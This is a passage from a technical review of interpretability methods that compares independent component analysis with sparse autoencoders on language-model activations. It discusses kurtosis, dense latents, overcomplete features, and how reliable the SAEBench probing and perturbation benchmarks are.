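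The residual stream starts from a fixed vector for each token, so word frequencies can produce heavy tails at any depth where that vector is still detectable. Conjecture also considers it likely that GPT-2 Small's activations reflect the statistics of its training text. Conjecture computed how often tokens occur together in 100,000 sequences from the Pile and found that the spectrum of the resulting matrix followed a clear power law. The covariance of the model's activations had a similar spectrum.

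*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examines the corresponding problem for SAEs. If a method finds features that look equally interpretable in a model with random weights, its results may reflect structure in the input text. Liu and Han do not report fitting ICA to an untrained model. Doing so would probably produce many components for single tokens. An untrained attention module also mixes in vectors from earlier positions, so some components might track a passage's topic through its vocabulary. Components such as the one for a reference back to one of two alternatives would be more surprising in an untrained model.

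A component for "after" found in an untrained model would still respond to "after", so its label would be correct. The comparison with an untrained model matters for the further claim that the trained model has learned to represent the property. Intervening on the component could provide separate evidence by testing whether the model uses it.

Training can also favour certain directions for reasons that have little to do with language. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why the coordinates of the residual stream have special significance in practice, although in theory they should not. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the optimizer that trains most language models, which rescales the update for each coordinate separately. They confidently ruled out two other candidates, layer normalization and the limited precision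 of computer arithmetic.

A follow-up, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which a network's parameter space is rotated before training and rotated back afterward. Plain stochastic gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. The choice of coordinates therefore affects what a model trained with Adam learns.

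A coordinate has a heavy tail across tokens when it becomes extreme on a few of them, as with massive activations. A value that is equally large on every token only shifts the mean, so subtracting the mean removes it. Conjecture found two outlier coordinates in GPT-2 Small, one positive and one negative, that were highly consistent across tokens and layers. Cunningham and colleagues found the residual-stream coordinates of their models no more interpretable than random directions, so special treatment by the optimizer does not seem to make a direction meaningful. To check a particular component, one can see whether its writing direction lies close to a coordinate axis.

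A projection can also have heavy tails because it varies more in some kinds of text than in others. Suppose 90% of tokens come from prose, where the projection is Gaussian with variance 1, and 10% come from code, where it is Gaussian with the same mean and variance 9. The overall variance is 1.8, the fourth moment is 27, and the excess kurtosis is $27/1.8^2 - 3 \approx 5.3$. The projection doesn't have heavy tails within either kind of text, and the direction need not represent an on/off property.

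Row normalization largely removes differences in scale that affect every direction by the same factor, which is the case *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures* covers, but it leaves differences specific to one direction. If code tokens vary much more than other tokens along one direction, most extreme examples on both sides of that projection would come from code. An annotator who looked at only one side might reasonably label the component "code" and miss that ordinary code tokens often score near zero.

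### Properties of many tokens

The formula predicts that ICA will have trouble finding common properties. A property present in 1% of tokens that accounts for 30% of a projection's variance gives an excess kurtosis of about 8.6, while one present in half of all tokens with the same share of the variance gives −0.18. FastICA can find light-tailed directions in principle, but the excess kurtosis of a common on/off property is never below −2 even without noise, and moderate noise makes its projection look almost Gaussian.

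Such properties seem to exist in language models. SAEs often contain dense latents, dictionary entries that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and some researchers have treated them as faults of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are, using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents, whereas removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 entries, which suggests that something in the activations produces the dense latents.

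Many dense SAE latents form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent both directions along a line. An independent component has positive and negative scores, so a single component could represent the whole line. But the projection onto that line would not be heavy-tailed if both directions were often active. For example, if the projection is +1 on 30% of tokens, −1 on another 30% and 0 on the rest, its excess kurtosis is −1.3.

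Sun and colleagues assigned some of the dense latents to categories:

- Position latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, and are always potentially useful for predicting punctuation.
- Meaningful-word latents distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words. In early layers, this distinction predicted whether many of them were active with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
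- Alphabet latents raise or lower the probability of next tokens that start with a particular letter. They make up 20% of the dense latents in layer 25.
- Nullspace latents lie largely in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing some of them changed how spread out the model's predictions were, apparently through the final normalization step.
- PCA latents mostly reconstruct the first principal component.

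ICA's position components seem to mark particular places in a text, while some of the dense position latents act more like running counts. A direction that rose steadily with position, in texts of equal length, would have a uniform distribution and an excess kurtosis of −1.2. The two position components in Liu and Han's audit respond to the beginning of a document and the start of an article after its title. Both conditions are rare, and the components have excess kurtosis of 11 and 12.

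Context-binding latents, another category, stay active over long stretches of text, but the topic they follow changes from one text to another. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent in a pair while Gemma continued a passage, then asked another language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that responded best to steering, the second model labeled 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage, and 53 to 80% when they came from other passages. If Gemma reuses a direction for whatever topic is current, a list of top examples from many documents would look incoherent even though the direction affected the output. However, Sun and colleagues cannot rule out that these latents have a fixed but very abstract meaning.

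They explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy combinations of sparse features. Because dense latents are often active together, an SAE could also find the right subspace but the wrong axes within it. ICA would have the same problem if the projections in that subspace were nearly Gaussian.

The one audited component with negative excess kurtosis, from layer 2 of GPT-2, may be a dense feature. Its value of −1.1 is too far from zero for an ordinary mixture of many sources. A strictly on/off property that holds for about 29% of tokens would give this value. It is also the only one of the 50 GPT-2 components that annotators rated unclear. The highest-scoring tokens are a poor guide to such a component, because a large part of the text may score nearly as high. A better way to look for its meaning would be to compare all tokens on one side of the distribution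 with all those on the other, for example by part of speech or position in the sentence.

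## How do independent components relate to SAE features?

ICA and SAEs both describe an activation as a sum of directions, each multiplied by a score. They differ in how they choose the directions and in how many they can use. The table compares Liu and Han's ICA fits with a typical SAE for an activation space of $d$ dimensions.

| | ICA | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Projections as far from Gaussian as possible | Accurate reconstruction from few active entries |
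| Number of directions | At most $d$ | Free choice, usually many times $d$ |
| Scores | Positive or negative | Zero or positive |
| Activity on one token | Nearly every score is nonzero | Typically tens to hundreds of entries |
| Correlation between scores | Zero over the fitting data | Unrestricted |
| How it computes scores | Linear map of the normalized activation | Linear map followed by a threshold |
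| Reconstruction | Exact with $d$ components | Approximate |
| Data for one layer | 1 million activations | 4 to 16 billion tokens in Gemma Scope |

Exact reconstruction is only weak evidence in ICA's favour, because any invertible matrix achieves it, including a random rotation. The reconstruction is also exact only for the normalized activation, so recovering the original requires storing its length. If ICA converges on a layer only with fewer than $d$ components, it loses whatever lies in the discarded directions.

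An SAE loses some information in every layer. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on activations from all layers of a model. With 64 times as many entries as dimensions and 32 active entries per activation, such an SAE left 9% of the variance unexplained in GPT-2 Small and 21% in Gemma 2 2B. SAEs trained on one layer at a time can come close to preserving the model's predictions. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes a set that averages 5 to 70 active entries, depending on the layer. Replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions gives a prediction loss of 3.3 to 3.6, compared with 3.3 for the unmodified model.

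### Fitting costs

Gemma Scope used 4,000 to 16,000 times as many tokens per SAE as Liu and Han used per layer. The gap in computation is smaller, because FastICA goes through its data many times. *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* lists 50 iterations for each layer, with 2,304 components and a million activations. By a rough count, that takes about $10^{15}$ multiplications and additions, while training an SAE with 16,384 entries on 4 billion tokens takes about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$, or 1,700 times as many.

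That ratio probably overstates ICA's advantage. Every Gemma layer in the later release took exactly 50 iterations, and every GPT-2 layer in *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* took exactly 20, which suggests that the fits stopped at a fixed limit rather than at convergence. The preprint's GPT-2 fits averaged 228 iterations per layer. With that many iterations, the Gemma ratio would be just under 400.

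Gemma Scope also took a lot of compute to train compared with other SAEs. Lawson and colleagues trained most of their SAEs in 12 to 24 hours on one consumer graphics card, and each SAE covered a whole model. Users don't need to train SAEs for a model that already has public ones, so ICA's lower compute requirement matters most for new models and for layers without public SAEs.

### Sparse coding as ICA with noise

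Barez and colleagues trace SAEs to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, which represent each observation with a few elements of a learned dictionary. ICA belongs to the same family of methods. Lawson and colleagues describe an SAE as ICA with an added noise model, fitted by gradient descent.

To see the connection, add noise to the ICA model, so that $x = As + \varepsilon$, where each coordinate of $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose the sources are independent and non-negative, each with the exponential density $e^{-s}$, which has an excess kurtosis of 6. For a given activation, the most probable sources are those that minimise

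$$\|x - As\|^2 + 2\sigma^2 \sum_j s_j .$$

This is the SAE loss from the first section, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2$ and dictionary directions of length 1. The sparsity penalty therefore corresponds to assuming that the sources are heavy-tailed, and its weight to the amount of noise. If there is no noise and $A$ is square and invertible, the sources must equal $A^{-1}x$, so there is no trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The problem then reduces to ICA, which chooses $A$ so that the sources look independent and non-Gaussian.

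The correspondence is only approximate in practice. An SAE's encoder estimates the strengths in one step, while the formula above requires a separate minimisation for every activation. SAE training also uses a single estimate of the sources for each activation, whereas a full statistical treatment would average over all possible source values.

A second connection holds exactly, but only for square dictionaries. Take whitened activations, rotate them, and let $s_{ij}$ be the score of component $j$ on token $i$. One way to learn a dictionary is to choose the rotation that maximises the sum of fourth powers,

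$$\sum_i \sum_j s_{ij}^4 .$$

Maximising this sum is the same as ICA with a kurtosis contrast, as the earlier comparison with varimax showed. It also makes each token's code sparse, because for a vector of length 1 the sum is 1 if only one component is active and $1/d$ if the activity is spread evenly. In this setting, sparse dictionary learning is therefore the same problem as searching for heavy-tailed components.

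### More features than dimensions

The equivalence no longer holds when the dictionary has more entries than the space has dimensions. In *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*, Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019) explain that one can still whiten the data, but the whitened mixing matrix has more columns than rows and so cannot be a rotation. The standard method, FastICA, fails because it searches only among rotations.

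Consider three features in two dimensions, with directions 60 degrees apart:

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \qquad a_2 = (0.5, 0.866), \qquad a_3 = (-0.5, 0.866).$$

Since $a_2 = a_1 + a_3$, the activation (0.5, 0.866) could mean that the second feature is active at strength 1, or that the first and third both are. A linear map gives the same scores in both cases, so no linear map can recover all three features, even one built with perfect knowledge of their directions.

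A sparse code can resolve most such cases. If each feature is active independently on 1% of tokens, the explanation with one active feature is 99 times as likely as the one with two. It also has half the sparsity penalty. Suppose only the first feature is active, at strength 2. The activation's dot products with the three directions are 2, 1 and −1, so a TopK SAE that keeps only the largest would correctly recover the first feature at strength 2. It would make mistakes only on the rare tokens where several features are active together.

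ICA returns two perpendicular axes for these three features. If the features have equal variance and one axis lies along $a_1$, the component scores are

$$0.816\,s_1 + 0.408\,s_2 - 0.408\,s_3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.707\,(s_2 + s_3).$$

The first component is mostly the first feature, with some interference from the others. The second is an equal blend of two features. This pair of axes fits the data barely better than any other. If the sources have Laplace distributions, the excess kurtosis is 1.5 in every direction, so a search based on kurtosis cannot tell one direction from another. Log-cosh varies slightly with direction, but whenever one axis lies on a feature, the other lies midway between two, which cancels most of the gain.

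The three directions are still identifiable in principle, because the full distribution of the data contains more information than its kurtosis. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, give an exact condition for the mixing to be unique when there are more sources than dimensions, and an algorithm for recovering it. Identifiability alone doesn't determine how much data the recovery needs.

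Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, show how large the gap can be. They place ten sources in two dimensions, with directions 18 degrees apart. The estimator is given the number of sources, their distribution and their spacing, and only has to find the angle by which the whole set is rotated. It needs at least about 60 million observations to get within 4.5 degrees of the true angle at least three times out of four, whatever that angle is. Their proposed method is guaranteed to achieve this with about 15 billion.

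The sources are hard to find because their equal spacing creates a symmetry that cancels every broad pattern that could reveal the angle, leaving only faint variation that repeats 20 times around the circle. Their result on the exponential rate implies that each further source eventually multiplies the required sample by between 4.6 and 21. Yet every projection in the ten-source example has an excess kurtosis of 0.6, so visible non-Gaussianity does not guarantee that the sources can be found.

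This is a deliberately symmetric case in two dimensions. A language model's features lie in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and they differ in strength and frequency, which should make some of them much easier to find. But there is a limit on how well any linear method can do on average. Let $M$ uncorrelated sources of unit variance fill a space of $d$ dimensions without noise, and let $b_j$ be the whitened direction of source $j$. The largest share of a projection's variance that source $j$ can supply, over all possible directions, is $\|b_j\|^2$. Because whitening makes the covariance equal to the identity,

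$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} \|b_j\|^2 = d .$$

The average share is therefore $d/M$. With 32,768 features in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, it is 2.3%. A feature with this share would have to occur on only about one token in 43,000 to produce an excess kurtosis of 23.5, the median of the audited GPT-2 components.

Some features can supply a much larger share of a component's variance than average, but only if others supply less. By the earlier estimate, the word "after" supplies 59% of its component's variance, and at most about 1,300 features could each reach that share. If GPT-2 does store tens of thousands of features, ICA can isolate only a minority of them and must blend or miss the rest.

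ICA Lens suggests several ways past this limit, including overcomplete ICA and a hybrid that combines ICA's compact basis with SAE-style sparse reconstruction.

### Nearest neighbours in the SAE dictionary

Liu and Han compared each independent component's writing direction in real models with the decoder directions of a public SAE for the same layer, and took the largest absolute cosine similarity. Most components had moderate values, though some had a close match and others only a very weak one. The median was moderate at every depth.

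They also checked whether the nearest SAE feature was active on the token where the component responded most strongly. The next table shows the audited components with the lowest, median and highest cosine in each model. The rank is the SAE feature's position among all features active on that token.

| Model and component | Excess kurtosis | Nearest cosine | Rank of that SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
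| GPT-2, "Water, Removed" | 6.7 | 0.10 | Inactive |
| GPT-2, "After" | 298 | 0.44 | 1 |
| GPT-2, "Conditional repetition" | 18 | 0.75 | 14 |
| Gemma, "71 in No." | 0.5 | 0.09 | Inactive |
| Gemma, "Accusation of bad behavior" | 4.3 | 0.43 | 33 |
| Gemma, "Female-centered narrative" | 10 | 0.73 | 3 |
| Qwen, "Certain name" | 1.0 | 0.08 | Inactive |
| Qwen, "Study protocol" | 46 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Qwen, "Either or, Whether or" | 5.0 | 0.68 | 3 |

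A large dictionary always contains something fairly close to any given direction. For $M$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the largest absolute cosine is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{d}} .$$

One GPT-2 feature in the study is numbered 29,658, which suggests a dictionary of 32,768 entries. For Gemma, the most likely size is 16,384, because Liu and Han's probing tests used the Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 entries. With these sizes, the chance level is about 0.16 for GPT-2 and 0.09 for Gemma. It depends only weakly on dictionary size, and with 32 times as many entries, Gemma's would be only 0.11.

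By this standard, the median components are well above chance, and Gemma's weakest match is no better than a random one. GPT-2's weakest match, at 0.10, is clearly below chance. About 180 of 32,768 random directions should be closer to the component than that, so the SAE's directions seem to be sparse in the part of the space where this component lies.

However, the formula assumes that directions are spread evenly over the space, which is unlikely here. Even after row normalization, activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both methods tend to place their writing directions along the high-variance ones. If the variance were concentrated enough that the space behaved like one with 100 equal dimensions, the chance level for GPT-2 would be roughly 0.4, close to the median in the table. A better baseline would keep ICA's whitening, replace its fitted rotation with a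 random one, and compute the nearest cosines again. Without that baseline, the moderate matches are hard to interpret, though the close ones are still convincing.

A component and an SAE feature can also behave similarly when their cosine is only moderate. The "After" component has a cosine of only 0.44 with its nearest SAE feature, but that feature is the strongest SAE feature on the component's top example. The moderate cosine may come from how ICA computes writing directions. Because $D = \Sigma R^\top$, each writing direction is the average of the centred activations, weighted by the component's score. ICA's scores are uncorrelated, so anything in the activation that tends to accompany "after" becomes part of that component's writing direction. An SAE can represent it with other features that are active at the same time.

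Close matches can help check existing labels. The SAE feature nearest to Gemma's "Female-centered narrative" component has a public label about positive affirmations and encouragement. In Liu and Han's tests, its activity was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who loves books, travel, beauty and cheese. It fell to 77 when they changed the pronoun to make the subject male, and to about 41 when they also changed the interests to cars, football and video games. They conclude that the feature responds more to gendered narrative than to encouragement. Changing the interests lowered the activity more than changing the pronoun did, so the feature may respond largely to topics stereotypically associated with women.

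### One sentence, token by token

Liu and Han then compared how ICA components and SAE features in GPT-2 Small behave across the sentence about Maya going to the bank "to deposit a check". For each token, they selected the component with the largest absolute score and the most active SAE feature. They plotted all the selected directions over the whole sentence, scaling each to its own maximum. The SAE features mostly peaked on one token or a short span. Several ICA components varied more smoothly, and some, like the layer-6 component described earlier, stayed active across the financial words.

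The SAE loss would produce much of this contrast by itself. Suppose the activation at "deposit" is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for the financial context and one for the word. An SAE could use a separate entry for each, with a total penalty of 2, or a single entry for "deposit in a financial context", which points halfway between them and has a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both codes reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a penalty about 30% lower. If "check" and "cash" had similar entries, each feature would peak on one word even though the financial context runs through the whole passage. A dictionary of 32,768 entries has room for far more of these combinations than a basis of 768 components.

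The SAE's threshold adds to the contrast because it sets weak responses to exactly zero, whereas a typical ICA score has an absolute value a little under 1 even on unrelated tokens. If a component's highest score in the sentence is 4, this background is about a fifth of the peak after scaling. This difference cannot explain the whole contrast, since the layer-6 financial component stayed near zero throughout the sentence about the library.

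One could separate the effect of thresholding from that of the learned directions by plotting the SAE encoder's values before the threshold, and ICA scores after zeroing all but the largest few on each token. If the two plots looked alike, the contrast between the methods would come mainly from thresholding. If the SAE's values still peaked on single words, its learned directions would themselves be more specific than ICA's. Neither result would show whether the model uses one financial signal or many word-specific ones, because each method's objective already favours one kind of description.

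### Missing features or blends?

Liu and Han conclude that the two methods recover related but non-redundant directions. The weak matches may mean that ICA found structure the SAE misses, perhaps because that structure has little variance and contributes little to reconstruction. Or a weakly matched component may be a blend of several SAE features, none of which resembles it closely. An equal blend of five perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.45 with each, about the same as the medians in the table.

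The components that match SAE features most weakly in Gemma and Qwen may be arbitrary, nearly Gaussian directions, which FastICA returns when it finds no more clear sources. Their excess kurtosis is 0.5 and 1.0, respectively, and annotators had little confidence in their labels. GPT-2's "Water, Removed" is a better candidate for something missing from the SAE, since its excess kurtosis is 6.7 and annotators were confident in its label. But the SAE could still represent "water" with entries that point in other directions.

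The nearest cosine cannot decide between these readings, but the SAE's reconstruction can. Let $r$ be a component's reading direction, $x$ an activation and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction by the SAE. Apart from a constant, the component's score is $r \cdot x$, which splits exactly into

$$r \cdot x = r \cdot b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,(r \cdot w_i^{\mathrm{dec}}) + r \cdot (x - \hat{x}).$$

Each term in the sum except the last is the contribution of one SAE entry, and the last is the SAE's reconstruction error. Because ICA works on normalized activations, every term must be divided by the length of $x$.

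An investigator would compute these terms on new documents, both on tokens where the component is strongly active and on similar tokens where it is not. If the difference in score between the two groups came mostly from one entry, the two methods would have found the same feature despite the low cosine. If it came from several entries, the component would be a blend of that SAE's features. If it came mostly from the last term, the SAE would have missed the component. The investigator should repeat the test with SAEs trained from other random seeds, since a feature missing from one SAE may appear in another.

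Even if the financial component is a blend of SAE features, that wouldn't show which method divides the activation better. The component might combine separate features for deposits, checks and cash, or the SAE might have split one financial feature into word-specific pieces. Adding the SAE directions one at a time could help distinguish these possibilities. If each direction made the model more likely to continue with financial text in general, that would favour a shared feature. If each affected only its own word and closely associated words, the component would more likely be a mixture of distinct features.

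## How do independent components and SAE features score in the same tests?

Overlap between ICA and SAE directions does not show which are more useful. Cunningham and colleagues scored both methods on the same test in 2023, and SAEs did better. Liu and Han's 2026 comparison used different tests, different models and a new fitting procedure, and its results were much more favourable to ICA.

### The 2023 comparison

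Cunningham and colleagues took 150 features from each of five sources in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model: an SAE with twice as many entries as the stream has dimensions, ICA, PCA, the coordinate axes and random directions. They scored the features with the automated method described earlier, in which one language model explains a feature and another uses the explanation to predict its activity.

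SAE features scored far higher than the other methods in early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. ICA was about level with the SAE at layer 4, and the SAE had little advantage over any method in the final layer. Overall, ICA scored highest among the alternatives to SAEs. When the researchers tested explanations only on randomly chosen text, scores fell, but SAEs stayed ahead, especially in the early layers.

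SAEs may work less well in later layers. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the scoring method may be at fault, because features in later layers can be more complex and are often best explained by their effect on the next token, which the score doesn't measure. If so, ICA's draw at layer 4 may be due more to the scoring method than to ICA itself.

SAEs with half as many dictionary entries as activation dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so dictionary size does not explain the SAEs' early lead over ICA, which returns fewer directions.

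Liu and Han blame the software, because the 2023 study by Cunningham and colleagues used the FastICA routine in scikit-learn, a general-purpose Python library, without optimising it for language-model activations. Cunningham and colleagues note that ICA converged slowly, so they fitted it to only about 4 million residual-stream activations, while they used as many for PCA as for the SAE.

Poor convergence is a more plausible part of this objection than a shortage of data. Four million activations are about 15 times $d^2$ for a 512-dimensional space, compared with 1.7 times in Liu and Han's own GPT-2 fits. But in their GPT-2 trials with a million raw activations, only 2 of 12 layers passed the strict rule. If the 2023 fits also used raw activations, many of their components may not have converged. Liu and Han did not repeat the 2023 scoring with their new procedure, so it is unknown how much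 a better fit would have helped.

### Sparse probing

Liu and Han instead used two tests from SAEBench, the benchmark that also appeared in the study of whitened SAEs. Sparse probing measures how well a handful of features can identify a property of a text. Suppose the task is to pick out articles about world affairs from AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic. The procedure has four steps:

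1. Run the language model on each article and compute every feature's activity on every token at one layer.
2. Average each feature over the article's tokens, leaving out special tokens.
3. Using the training articles, find the $k$ features whose averages differ most between world news and other news.
4. Train a linear classifier on those $k$ numbers and measure its accuracy on new articles.

To put signed ICA scores on the same footing as SAE activity, Liu and Han split each score $s_j$ into two non-negative halves,

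$$f_j^+ = \max(s_j, 0), \qquad f_j^- = \max(-s_j, 0),$$

and let the procedure select each half separately. GPT-2's 768 components become 1,536 candidate features.

The split keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling when step 2 averages them. If a 100-token article has one token scoring +20 and another scoring −20, together they add nothing to the signed average. After the split, each adds 0.2 to the average of its own half. If the other scores are independent standard Gaussian noise, each half has a background average of about 0.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 across articles. An extra 0.2 is then easy to notice, even though ICA gives nearly every token a nonzero score.

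Liu and Han averaged accuracy over eight datasets and two layers per model (6 and 10 in GPT-2 Small, 12 and 20 in both Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base). They plotted accuracy against $k$ for ICA, PCA, public SAEs, ITDA and Matryoshka SAEs. ITDA (inference-time decomposition of activations) is a form of sparse coding that needs little training. A Matryoshka SAE is trained so that the first part of its dictionary also works as a smaller dictionary.

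| Alternative to ICA | Models | Purpose of the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public SAEs | All three | Large learned dictionaries | ICA competitive in every model |
| ITDA | All three | Sparse coding with little training | ICA consistently better |
| PCA | All three | Variance instead of non-Gaussianity | ICA consistently better |
| Reduced Matryoshka SAEs, two sizes | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Learned dictionaries with fewer entries | ICA better |

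The comparison with PCA is the most informative about ICA's objective. As with word embeddings, the two methods' scores contain the same information if both keep all dimensions, so a lead for ICA when $k$ is small means that its axes line up better with the properties being tested. PCA must also have received row-normalized activations, because otherwise part of the lead could come from normalization.

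The Matryoshka result suggests that shrinking an SAE's dictionary is not enough to make it as good as ICA for this purpose. But the result covers one layer of one model, and the first part of a dictionary trained at several sizes may differ from an SAE trained only at that smaller size. Training an SAE on the same million activations, with as many dictionary entries as ICA has components, would be a more direct comparison.

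### Targeted probe perturbation

A feature can help predict a topic without being a good handle for changing it. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures the effect of deleting features. In the news example, the procedure first trains one linear classifier, or probe, for each topic. It then finds the $N$ features most associated with world news, sets them to zero, reconstructs the activations and tests all the probes again. The score is

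$$\mathrm{TPP}(N) = \Delta_{\text{own}}(N) - \Delta_{\text{other}}(N),$$

where $\Delta_{\text{own}}$ is the accuracy lost by the topic's own probe and $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is the average accuracy lost by the other probes. The benchmark repeats this for each topic and averages the results. If deleting 20 features lowers the world-news probe from 95% to 75% and the other probes from 95% to 92%, the score for that topic is 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17. A method scores badly if its deletions do nothing, and also if they damage every probe equally.

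For ICA, Liu and Han deleted halves of components, recombined the remaining halves into signed scores, and used the writing map to turn the scores into an activation. They compared ICA only with the public SAEs, on two datasets and the same layers as before.

ICA had higher TPP scores than the SAEs in all three models when $N$ was small or medium. Deleting a few of its features damaged the intended probe but affected the others comparatively little. With larger $N$, the SAEs caught up and in some cases scored higher.

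A large dictionary may split a topic into word-specific entries, as in the earlier example of financial words. Removing the topic would then require deleting all of them, which could explain ICA's early lead. Liu and Han did not test this explanation.

Deleting $N$ features also removes a much larger share of a small basis than of a large dictionary. The next table shows the share of available features removed at $N = 500$.

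| Method and model | Features available | Share deleted when $N = 500$ |
|---|---|---|
| ICA, GPT-2 Small | 1,536 halves | 33% |
| ICA, Gemma 2 2B | Probably 1,152 halves | 43% |
| ICA, Qwen 3.5 2B Base | Up to about 4,000 halves | At least 12% |
| Gemma Scope SAE, Gemma 2 2B | About 16,000 entries | 3% |

The Gemma figure for ICA is inferred. All 29 audited components from layers 8 to 24 have an index of 575 or lower, which suggests that those layers kept 576 components.

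These shares understate the difference. On any token, one of the two halves of every ICA component is nonzero, so deleting 500 of Gemma's 1,152 halves would typically change more than 200 scores. An SAE has perhaps a hundred active entries on a token, and deleting an inactive entry changes nothing. Liu and Han attribute ICA's decline at $N = 500$ to deleting so much of its basis that everything is disturbed.

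Comparing the methods at equal $N$ is still fair for an investigator who wants to inspect or edit only a few features. A better test of how selective the deletions are would match the damage to the intended probe across methods and then compare the harm to the other probes. One could also match how much the deletions change the activation.

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Even a clear lead in TPP may mean little. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench's main measures of SAE quality and recommended that researchers stop using TPP.

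Chanin first repeated each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The SAE came from Gemma Scope and had about 65,000 entries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The last column of the table shows how far apart the scores of two single runs must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
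| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| TPP, $N = 50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, $N = 500$ | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

At $N = 50$, two SAEs could be distinguished from a single run of each only if one scored almost twice as high as the other. For small $N$, the standard deviation was between 16% and 39% of the score. Noise alone probably cannot explain ICA's lead, since Liu and Han averaged over layers and datasets and found the same pattern in three models. But averaging would not remove a bias that always favours the same kind of method.

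Chanin found signs of such a bias by testing SAEs at many points during training. When $N$ was 50 or more, every SAE's TPP scores fell as training went on, so a barely trained SAE would score higher than a finished one. Chanin's SAEs trained on at most 1.5 billion tokens. The public SAEs in Liu and Han's comparison had trained on far more, so they may have been at a disadvantage unrelated to ICA.

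To test whether the benchmark scores measure quality, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 entries, on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Chanin matched the entries with the true feature directions, measured quality by the average cosine, and calculated its rank correlation with the scores.

For TPP, the correlation was −0.03 at $N = 10$, 0.46 at $N = 100$ and 0.60 at $N = 500$. A control with features too rare for an SAE of this size to learn should have shown no correlation, but it gave 0.42, 0.75 and 0.71, so the higher values at large $N$ are not reassuring either. ICA did best at small $N$, where TPP was least related to quality. The experiment tested only SAEs, so it cannot show whether TPP is equally misleading for ICA, but it gives no reason to trust a lead at small $N$.

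Liu and Han cite the audit and accept that TPP should not be used alone to measure feature quality. The audit raised similar objections to the spurious correlation removal test. These objections weaken the evidence for two of the three improvements reported earlier for whitened ReLU SAEs.

Sparse probing tracked quality better. When the task was to detect a single feature that the SAE was large enough to learn, the correlation with quality was 0.70 at $k = 1$, 0.76 at $k = 4$ and 0.49 at $k = 16$. It dropped at $k = 16$ because almost every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate, although their average cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two methods can therefore get similar scores at large $k$ even though one has recovered the underlying features much better.

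The test is also too imprecise to rank methods with similar scores. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each, and at $k = 1$ a different variant scored best for each seed. Liu and Han fitted ICA only once per layer, so a small gap between ICA and an SAE could change with another fit. Their results support calling ICA "competitive", as they do, better than they would support a ranking.

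The most reliable measure in the audit was sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets. The standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.001 at $k = 1$ and 0.002 at $k = 5$. Scoring ICA components with sae-probes would be a straightforward way to check the 2026 result.

### Random dictionaries as a control

Matching an SAE is impressive only if the SAE does much better than chance. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by fixing parts of an SAE at random values and training the rest. In the frozen-decoder version, the dictionary directions stay random, but the encoder can learn when to use them. In the frozen-encoder version, the decoder is trained but the encoder directions stay random, so they determine which contexts activate each entry, apart from a learned threshold. In the soft-frozen version, the decoder directions can change during training, but each must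 keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

These SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, with 73,728 entries for Gemma 2 2B and an average of 160 active entries. The table gives the layer 12 results for BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the number of active entries across a batch of tokens. The directions in the frozen-decoder row are random, drawn to match the covariance of the activations.

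| Version | Variance explained | Probing, $k = 1$ | Probing, $k = 5$ | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The causal-editing test copies selected feature values from one word to another. For instance, it might copy values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", then check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

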